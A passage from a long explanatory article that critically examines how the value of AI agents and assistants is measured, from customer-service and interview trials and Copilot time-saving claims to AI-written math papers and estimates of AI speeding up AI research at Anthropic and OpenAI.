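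Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and did not register the trial or have its statistics independently reviewed. The results are also hard to reconcile. Revenue with Javo was 10.0% higher than with no agent and 16.9% higher than with an otherwise identical agent running GPT-5.2, which implies that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue by about 6%. It could have done so by irritating customers, but the shopping platform's much older chatbot raised sales. The comparison with human staff is less puzzling and agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding.

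Extra sales also don't guarantee extra profit. If each shopper on the platform had needed one chat at Javo's price of six cents, the 27 cents of extra sales would have covered the cost of the chat only if the profit margin on those sales was above 22%.

### Job interviews by an AI

In recruitment, an agent's activity is the number of interviews it completes, but the employer wants people who take the job and stay. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) measured both with a recruitment company that hires customer-service workers in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. A person interviewed 13,557 applicants by phone or face to face, an AI voice agent interviewed 40,103 by phone, and the rest could choose between a person and the AI. The AI interviewed alone, but human recruiters reviewed every interview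 and decided whom to hire.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still employed a month later than interviews by the company's recruiters. Most of the recruiters had expected the AI to do no better than they did, and many expected it to do worse. The AI's interviews covered a median of nine set topics, compared with five in the recruiters' interviews, which may have given recruiters more to base a decision on.

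Offers alone would be weak evidence, because recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and may have judged their own more harshly. But if they had lowered their standards for the AI's applicants, more of those hires should have left early. In both groups, 82% of those who started work were still employed after a month. The AI therefore seems to have found a larger number of suitable people, but not better ones. In a later version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. One month is a short test in an industry where up to 60% of workers may leave each year, but one-month retention is much closer to what employers want than a count of interviews.

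The interviews also moved some of the work to a later stage, much as coding agents do. Among remote applicants who were eventually hired, the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 to 6.7 days because recruiters took longer to review conversations they had not held. The whole process took a median of 22 days instead of 19, although that difference could be due to chance.

The saving was also uncertain. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier. At the lowest price, the AI recovers an assumed $10,000 set-up cost after 8,475 interviews, but at the highest it never does. Where a human interview costs $6.37, the AI pays off at every price considered. These estimates count only the cost of interviewing, so they leave out the extra hires and any extra review time. After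 the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.

### Costs outside the company's records

Even these studies observe only part of what customers and applicants gain or lose. A bad chat may not lead a customer to leave until a contract ends, long after an eight-day experiment is over. Satisfaction scores don't fill the gap, because most people never give one. In an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), support workers handled 2.56 million chats and received about 390,000 ratings, roughly one for every seven chats. The customers who gave up may well be among those who didn't leave a rating.

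Trust is also hard to measure, and people's reactions to AI vary widely. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 experiment in which telling customers upfront that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by almost 80%. Javo identified itself as an AI and still matched human staff. In the recruitment study, 78% of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI, possibly because it could interview them immediately, but 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to it. Neither study could detect people who heard about the agent and stayed away.

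Finally, a company can save money by making its customers do more of the work. Suppose an agent that charges $0.99 replaces a $6 conversation with an employee, but the customer spends an extra 20 minutes rephrasing the question. The company saves about $5. If the customer's time is worth $20 an hour, the customer loses $6.67, so the two together are worse off. An agent can also save customers time, for example by answering at midnight so that they don't have to wait on the phone the next morning. A resolution rate doesn't measure the time customers lose or save, but a company could estimate both by recording how long customers spend, across every channel they use, from their first message until the problem is solved.

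## Office assistants and agents: hours saved and work passed to colleagues

When an agent wastes a customer's time, the loss falls on the customer. In an office, the recipient is usually a colleague, so the employer gains the minutes that AI saves the writer of a document but loses any extra minutes its readers spend on it. Most published figures for office AI cover only the writer's minutes, and some don't measure even those.

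Much of the evidence concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It drafts documents, summarises emails and meetings, and answers questions about a company's files. It is separate from the Copilot that writes code.

### How six minutes becomes a money figure

Microsoft gives its customers a dashboard that starts with the number of active users, defined as anyone who has used Copilot at least once in 28 days. Even people who rarely use Copilot can therefore count as active. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the UK Department for Business and Trade, reports that 64% of the department's licence holders used Copilot in an average week, but that licence holders averaged only 72 actions each in three months, or little more than one per working day.

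The dashboard then converts actions into hours and hours into money:

*assisted hours = length of meetings summarised + 6 minutes × other actions*

*assisted value = assisted hours × $72*

The other actions are mostly searches, summaries and drafts. The six-minute figure comes from two small studies, in which 163 people looked for information and 147 wrote a blog post. A drafted email counts as six minutes saved as soon as Copilot generates it, even if the employee deletes it. The $72 hourly rate is a default based on American labour statistics, and customers can change it.

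Suppose each of 1,000 employees summarises four one-hour meetings in a month and takes 40 other actions. The dashboard would credit each employee with eight hours, worth $576,000 across all 1,000. Half of that comes from the meeting summaries, each counted as the full length of the meeting, and Microsoft cites no study to support counting them this way. An employee who attends an hour-long meeting and then asks for a summary is credited with an assisted hour, and so is every colleague who does the same. If each summary were counted as six minutes, like each of the other actions, the total would fall to $316,800.

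Microsoft describes these hours as a general estimate and calls them "assisted" rather than "saved". In late 2025 it began counting meetings for which an employee had only opened an automatic recap, and told customers that their figures would rise, even for past months.

Customers make bolder claims. According to Hersum (2025), writing for Microsoft, Vodafone found that Copilot saves its users three hours a week, and Lumen Technologies expects it to save the company's sales teams $50 million a year. To convert saved hours into money, a company usually has to assume that each hour is worth what it pays the employee for it. This may be true if a salesperson spends the hour on another customer. If the salesperson takes a longer break instead, they benefit but the employer gains nothing. Some of the reported hours may also be for tasks that nobody would have done by hand, so counting them as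 saved can overstate the value gained.

### A randomised trial in 66 companies

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how Copilot changed people's work. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large companies gave it to a randomly chosen half of the 7,137 employees in the study. The researchers then tracked both halves for six months, using Microsoft's records of when people read emails, joined meetings and edited documents. These records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they don't show what the emails and documents said.

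Employees with access used Copilot in 41% of weeks on average, and about one in ten never used it. The researchers therefore made two estimates, one for everyone who received access and one for regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks:

| | Average before | Change with access | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email per week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours of "concentration time" per week | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
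| Email conversations answered per week | 13.6 | −0.1 (n.s.) | −0.2 (n.s.) |
| Hours in Teams meetings per week | 5.2 | +0.1 (n.s.) | +0.2 (n.s.) |
| Documents completed per week | 0.8 | +0.03 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) |
| Days to complete a shared document | 12.0 | −1.7 | −3.0 |

*n.s. = not statistically significant*

The clearest gain was in email. Regular users spent 31% less time on it, yet answered about as many conversations as before and at least as quickly. The 3.6-hour estimate may be too high because it is based on attributing the whole effect to regular users, and people who used Copilot less often probably saved some time too. Short gaps between emails are also counted as time on email, so part of the drop could come from people handling their inbox in fewer, longer sittings.

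How people used the freed time is unclear. "Concentration time" means any stretch of at least half an hour in the working day without email, so it can include breaks as well as focused work. Employees finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 25% sooner, but did not finish significantly more documents overall. Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clear measure of productivity.

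People used Copilot most in meetings, but the time they spent in meetings did not change. The dashboard counts a full hour saved for each hour of meeting summarised, but the trial found no sign of that saving. A summary may still spare someone from taking notes.

Dillon and colleagues think the pattern arises because employees can change how they handle email on their own, whereas a team has to agree to shorten or drop a meeting. If so, Copilot should have changed work more in teams where more people had it. The researchers found no significant difference, but the test was too weak to settle the point, because even in the half of the sample whose close colleagues had the most licences, only 37% of those colleagues had one.

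Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, whose marketing staff recruited the companies. They still published the flat results for meetings and documents, which do little to help sell Copilot. The trial's earliest data is also more than two years old, and both the tool and people's habits have changed since.

### Twenty-six minutes a day in the civil service

The UK government ran a much larger trial without random assignment. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 20,000 government employees received licences in the last three months of 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*).

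Saving 26 minutes a day comes to about 95 hours over a year of 220 working days. At £25 an hour, 20,000 people would save the government about £48 million a year. However, the 26 minutes is a guess, because each person had to imagine how long the work would have taken without Copilot, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such guesses can be. The civil servants' figure is not outlandish, though, because the randomised trial found a saving on email alone of about 15 minutes a day for people with access and 43 for regular users.

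The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and added a comparison group of staff without the tool. Users' job satisfaction was 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, and they rated the quality of their work 0.49 points higher. But Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* notes that the department had not allocated licences at random or surveyed anyone beforehand. The users may already have been happier in their jobs.

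The Department for Business and Trade examined the reported time savings more closely. It gave out 1,000 Copilot licences, about 70% of them to volunteers, and asked the holders to keep a diary for a week. It received 300 usable diaries covering 1,424 tasks. For each task, people recorded how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they had used the result, and whether they had done the task only because they had Copilot. If they had not used the result or would not otherwise have done the task, the department counted all the time spent on it as a loss.

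| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Hours saved, after subtracting unused and extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Multiplying the savings for each kind of task by the number of those tasks gives roughly four and a half hours saved per diary for the week, or two hours after the subtraction. The figure drops because the savings reported on discarded and extra work no longer count, and the time people spent on that work now counts as a loss. The subtraction probably removes too much, since it treats extra tasks as worthless even though someone chose to do them. The first column overstates the gain by valuing these tasks at all the hours they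 would have taken by hand. If people judged their times correctly, the real gain is somewhere between the two figures.

The department also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and had an analyst mark the results without knowing who had used it. Those with Copilot summarised reports better and took 13 minutes, compared with 42 for those without. They made slides in 11 minutes, compared with 19, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the other group scored 5. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis, although the diaries had shown a time saving there. Eleven people are too few to establish the size of any of these differences. But the slides illustrate a problem with diaries, which would record the eight minutes saved but not any time the next person spends correcting the errors.

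The Department for Business and Trade wrote that it had no robust evidence that time savings from Copilot led to higher productivity. It had collected little data on the question because this was not a key aim, so the evaluation does not show that Copilot fails to raise productivity. Six colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement in the work of those who had them. Some users said they had spent the saved time on policy work, others on training or a lunchtime walk.

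### Work passed to the reader

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a coaching company, gave the name "workslop" to documents that leave work for their readers. 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* quotes them defining it as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward. It might be a long, fluent report that doesn't answer the manager's question.

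The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States. Fortune (2025) reports that 40% had received workslop in the past month and spent almost two hours dealing with each instance. From these times and people's salaries, the researchers estimated a cost of $186 a month per person, and more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The two figures fit together only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received any:

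*10,000 employees × 40% × $186 × 12 months ≈ $8.9 million*

Spread over the whole workforce, the cost is about $74 a month.

An even larger correction comes from BetterUp's own researcher Alex Liebscher, who told Jacobs in *Stop the workslop* that the two hours are only about 20 minutes more than people would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. If the same documents would have arrived anyway, AI accounts for about a sixth of the estimate, or $1.5 million a year instead of $9 million. If AI also leads people to send documents they wouldn't otherwise have written, the full two hours count for each of those, but the survey doesn't show how many there are.

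Time lost by colleagues can cancel the time an employee saves by using AI. Suppose an employee saves an hour by having AI write a report, but each reader loses 20 minutes. With one reader, the company still saves 40 minutes. With three, it saves nothing, and with a department of 30, it loses nine hours overall. In every case, the employee would truthfully say they had saved an hour.

Respondents gave all of these times from memory, and readers often have to guess whether AI wrote something. A person irritated by a bad report may be quick to blame AI. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents estimated 15.4% of the work they receive is workslop, and this estimate has the same weakness. BetterUp also presents its own platform as a solution to the problem.

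A year later, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reported the same complaint from a different survey. In it, 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient, who had to verify claims, cut excess text or redo the job. One resented colleagues who answered a question by pasting in an AI's reply, and asked them to "assume I've already asked the AI". Another objected to documents that arrived with a request to check them for accuracy, which the sender could have done first. These responses are evidence that the problem exists, but they don't support BetterUp's dollar figure, since nobody timed the extra work. Some people also became wary of everything the same colleague sent afterwards, a harm that counting hours would miss.

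### Earnings, hours and company results

If office AI saved a lot of valuable time, it should eventually affect pay, working hours or companies' results. The economists Humlum and Vestergaard looked for effects on pay and hours in Denmark, where 41% of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023. According to Dillon and colleagues' summary of Humlum and Vestergaard's follow-up study, this widespread use had no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

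That result does not rule out a gain from the tools. Pay can stay the same while the employer keeps the whole gain, and employees who finish early may work at an easier pace for the rest of the day. Dillon and colleagues regard the Danish finding as consistent with their own, since workers have good reason to like a tool that cuts their time on email even if it never raises their pay.

In a survey of about 6,000 executives that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026, most reported that AI had had no effect on their business so far. Executives' impressions can be wrong, and a realistic gain would be hard to notice. Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day. If a third of the staff save that much and put half of it to good use, output rises by about 1%, which a manager could hardly distinguish from a good sales month. The survey is therefore strong evidence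 against claims that AI has already transformed most companies, but only weak evidence against a modest gain.

The usual reply is that effects lag behind adoption. Companies often have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, and in the Copilot trial most employees had hardly any colleagues with the same tool. The weak-link model would predict a similar delay in offices where the people who approve reports work no faster than before. The Danish data and the Copilot trial also date from when office AI mostly drafted and summarised.

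The lag explanation fits almost any disappointing result unless someone specifies how long the lag should last and which companies should recover first. In Chen and Stratton's records from software companies, which run to March 2026, reviews slowed and completed work did not rise significantly. This is consistent with a lag caused by slow approval, but the records don't show that the lag is ending.

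### An agent that works for 26 minutes

Full agents may be more valuable than assistants because they can return a finished piece of work. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the AI company Perplexity to compare two of its own products: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent that breaks a job into steps and carries them out. Across 10,000 cases in which the same person gave both products an almost identical first request, Computer worked on its own for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds.

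The 26-minute figure measures activity, so an agent that produced the same report in five minutes would score far lower despite being more useful. The figure does show that people are willing to hand over long jobs. They stopped Computer in 3.7% of sessions, about as rarely as Search (3.4%). Yang and colleagues take the low stop rate as a sign of trust, though people may have just gone to do something else.

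Dissatisfaction is a closer measure of value, and it was 55% lower per request with Computer, but the researchers inferred it from the tone of the user's next message. Someone who gave up after a useless answer and sent nothing more would not count as dissatisfied, much as Fin's resolution count includes customers who stop replying. The matching may also favour Computer, because people often repeat a request when the first answer was unsatisfactory. If most of these users tried Search first, the sample contains unusually many of Search's failures.

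The largest claim is that Computer cuts the time for a task from 269 minutes to 36, and its cost by 94%, compared with a person who has only Search. Yang explains in an essay with the same title as the paper, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, that the researchers estimated how long people take instead of observing it. They assigned a human working time to each action that Computer performed and Search could not, then added up these times. By this method, an agent that takes twice as many steps as it needs appears to save its user more work. Salesforce's agentic work units have the same flaw.

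The 36 minutes match the agent's 26 plus the ten that the researchers assumed a person would spend supervising it. Their conclusion does not depend on that exact figure, because supervision would have to take about four hours to cancel the time saved. A language model's estimates agreed with the first method, and the 25 users they interviewed reported even larger speedups, from 5 to 300 times. Yang advises reading all these figures as orders of magnitude and notes that the users were early enthusiasts.

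None of the three figures shows whether the finished work was correct. An earlier paper, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), compared agents and people on the same kinds of computer work and found that the agents were 88% to 97% faster and 90% to 96% cheaper, almost exactly the savings claimed for Computer. But the agents' work was worse, and some of it contained fabrications. Computer may well make fewer such errors than those 2025 agents. Its users also seem to check its work, since their follow-up requests shifted towards verifying and extending it. But although a user can notice within ten minutes that a four-hour report lacks a chart, finding an invented sales figure can take much longer, and if the user misses it, the next reader has to find it.

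## Research agents: manuscripts, solved problems and progress in AI itself

Mathematics is a good field for finding out what an agent's finished documents are worth, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean and reject any false one. An invented sales figure, by contrast, can get past several readers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not yet released. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), they cover 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects.

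### What the 722 manuscripts count

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 problems given to the model | Attempts |
| 722 manuscripts | Documents written |
| 372 problems | Questions on which the model made some progress or found a full solution |
| About 45% with proof code | Manuscripts that a computer can help to check |
| Three withdrawn | Manuscripts with errors found within a day |

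The number of manuscripts is the least informative of these. There are about two per problem, and OpenAI could have changed the number by splitting or combining papers. The count of 372 problems is closer to what mathematicians want, but partial progress counts the same as a complete solution, and a minor question the same as a famous one.

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports 4,000 attempts, which puts the success rate at about 9%. OpenAI had disclosed less about an earlier set of ten results. It said each had cost under $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Even with the attempts disclosed, the 9% depends on how hard the chosen problems were, so it can't be compared with another model's rate on a different list.

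Failed attempts also add to the time spent per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took ChatGPT Pro roughly three hours of thinking. If each of the 4,000 attempts took that long, OpenAI used about 32 hours for each problem on which the model made progress. That is still far less than the months a mathematician may spend on an open problem.

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts because a single sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The three are only 0.4% of the 722, but a day is not long enough to find every mistake, and one mistake can affect several papers when they build on each other.

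The 45% comes from the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). That is about 325 manuscripts, which leaves almost 400 for people to check without Lean. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent, so producing them took people hardly any time. If an expert needed a day to check each of the 400, checking them all would take one person almost two years.

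A computer can verify a proof, but it can't judge whether the theorem matters or explain the idea behind it. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the papers "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

### Solved problems and understanding

On 11 September, a few weeks earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to AI companies using famous open problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the companies' race to solve them harms mathematics.

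The number of solved problems was long a good proxy for new understanding, because someone who solved a famous problem had usually invented a new method along the way and could teach it to others. If an agent produces a correct proof that nobody has yet understood, that number goes up without any gain in understanding, which is an example of Goodhart's law in mathematics.

However, a correct proof that solves an important problem has value whoever finds it. Mathematicians often prove that a theorem holds if some conjecture is true. Once the conjecture is proved, the theorems that depend on it hold unconditionally and can be used immediately. A disproof is also useful, because it stops people from spending years trying to prove something false. People can also study an agent's proof. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results and promised to fund workshops on the major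 ones.

The disagreement is partly about whether anyone will do that studying. Explaining someone else's proof has usually earned less credit than finding it, and it can take just as long. The case for AI proofs is strongest when other mathematicians need the result as a tool, and weaker when the problem mattered mainly for the ideas people expected to develop while solving it. How often mathematicians use the 372 results in their own work would be a better measure than the number of problems, but two months after the release it is too early to count.

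### Paper counts as a measure of scientists

Paper counts also affect people's careers. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, called for action on the problems that AI poses for mathematical research. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), the declaration reserves credit for humans. But a person who takes credit for work done largely by an agent can quickly build up a long list of papers.

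In November 2026, the public list of submissions to STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 submissions for each of the two previous editions. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public, carry their authors' names, and must come with a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

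Submissions doubled despite the limit of five per author, which does little to stop many people from each submitting one or two extra papers. The video rule is more interesting because it tests whether authors understand their work, which a paper used to imply. But an author can rehearse a short talk, so the video is a weaker test than a conversation with questions.

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has also limited submissions for 2027 to 20 papers per person, or one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field. The one-paper limit should discourage people from flooding the conference with AI-written work under new names. But it also forces a doctoral student with two good papers to hold one back, while an established professor can submit 20.

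Hiring committees have a similar problem. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones. Committees would also test how well candidates understand those works. A fourth recent paper would not improve a candidate's chances, so candidates would have little reason to write one just to raise their publication count. But committees would have to read and discuss the three papers, which takes far longer than counting publications.

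Evidence of rising output appeared well before the agents of 2026. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied about two million preprints, papers that researchers post before publication. Authors whose writing showed signs of AI went on to post about a third more papers on the main site for physics, mathematics and computer science, and over half more on the sites for biology and social science. Complex writing also stopped being a sign of good work. It was associated with a better chance of publication in papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance in papers with them.

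Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, covering decades of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations, but the range of topics studied with AI was almost 5% narrower. AI did not necessarily cause the threefold difference, because ambitious scientists may adopt new methods sooner. The narrower range is still a reason for caution in judging science by adding up individual records, since each scientist can do better by moving to a topic with plenty of data even if science as a whole then explores less.

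### How Anthropic measures its own research

AI companies also use agents to develop the next generation of AI. How much agents speed up this research affects how soon more powerful models arrive. Anthropic has published the most figures on this speedup. In its December 2025 study, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 132 engineers and researchers estimated that they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Merged pull requests per engineer per day had risen by 67%.

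These staff would not have done 27% of their AI-assisted work without AI. This extra work included interactive dashboards that were nice to have. If 60% of their work was AI-assisted, the extra work made up about 16% of everything they did.

The counts rose much faster in 2026, and by May Claude Code was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Code merged per contributor, compared with 2021 to 2024, was 2.5 times as high in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the last figure implies for research output. Kwa starts with a standard economic formula, which assumes that people keep spending the same share of their time on coding:

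*growth in a researcher's output = (growth in code)^(share of time spent coding)*

If researchers spend half their time coding and see no gain on their other work, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output.

The result depends little on how easily code can replace other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less time coding as it got faster, so coding must be about 23 times as fast to explain eight times the code. They would use the freed time for other work, and output would be 2.75 times as high. If code is a very good substitute, researchers would code nearly all day, so coding only 4.2 times as fast would explain the same eightfold rise, and output would be 3.07 times as high. Kwa's estimate is 2.3 to 2.7 times if AI speeds up important code less than trivial code.

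The content of the extra lines is a larger uncertainty. Kwa estimates from METR's first trial that developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines with AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times the code, which the simple formula converts to 2.1 times the output. But AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when the figure was 2.5 times, so longer code probably explains little of the later rise to 8.

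Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on each other and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times but notes that others at METR disagree.

### Surveys of the people doing the research

Fewer than 20 Anthropic staff estimated how much Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity for its system card, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice their output without AI. In February 2026, the month the model was released, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed on a podcast that coding models gave a total speedup of 15% to 20%.

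These figures are not as contradictory as they look, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula by Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

*pace of research = (effective labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45*

If computing power stayed the same, doubling every researcher's effective labour would speed up AI progress by 46%, and Kwa's figure of 2.8 times would speed it up by 77%. Researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

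By April, the gap between reported output and the pace of research had become harder to explain. In a Slack poll of 130 people for the Mythos Preview system card, the median respondent reported 4 times the output, which would make research about 2.1 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. But Anthropic wrote in the same card that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the survey result is more likely to be wrong than Anthropic's statement about the acceleration. Redwood thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question in some detail would put the labour speedup closer to 1.5 times than 4, and a 1.5 times speedup would raise the pace of research by only about 25%.

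Anthropic used an earlier survey as evidence in a February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that report and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. After its own survey of technical workers, METR advised AI companies to ask about value instead of speed and to question managers as well.

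### Pretraining loss as a measure of results

Another approach is to ignore how researchers spend their time and measure how good their models become. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

*loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)*

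A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. If the probability rises to 60%, the loss falls to 0.51. OpenAI calls this loss "log-perplexity" and measured it on a fixed sample of its own code.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from a model's size and training, would have suggested a slowdown. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare confirmation from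 a closed laboratory that pretraining is still improving.

Busywork can't improve this measure, because unnecessary code and unwanted dashboards don't change the next model's loss. Testing on private code also makes it less likely that a model has memorised the answers.

But we can't tell from loss who or what caused an improvement. Loss falls when a company uses more computing power, finds better data or improves its methods, and a better method has the same effect whether a person or an agent thought of it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer gw gives an explanation that doesn't involve agents. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the line bent sharply because delayed scaling and ordinary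 human research arrived together. The timing fits, and gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to be certain.

Estimating the agents' share would require OpenAI to disclose how much computing power each model used, which improvements lowered the loss, and how much agents contributed to each. Even then, someone would have to judge how long people would have taken to find the same improvements.

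A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into a more capable model. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted on 5 December that OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend while two measures of capability do not. One of these is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens. A model that reasons well at length can do better on a benchmark than expected from its loss.

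Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss is unaffected by reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. If algorithms matter this much, it is important to know how many of the improvements come from agents, which neither company's curve shows.

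### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to answer that question from inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens.

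The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

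METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. But most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

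Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help competitors. That is a legitimate reason, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgment on the point the index can't settle.

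There is again a rival explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so they may simply have had the same speedup later.

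METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes the pace a year later mostly to AI. If the acceleration came from a single gain from a new training method, progress should stay steady at the higher rate, as it did at OpenAI, whereas if it came from agents that keep getting better at research, the rate should rise further.

### Safety commitments that depend on the measure

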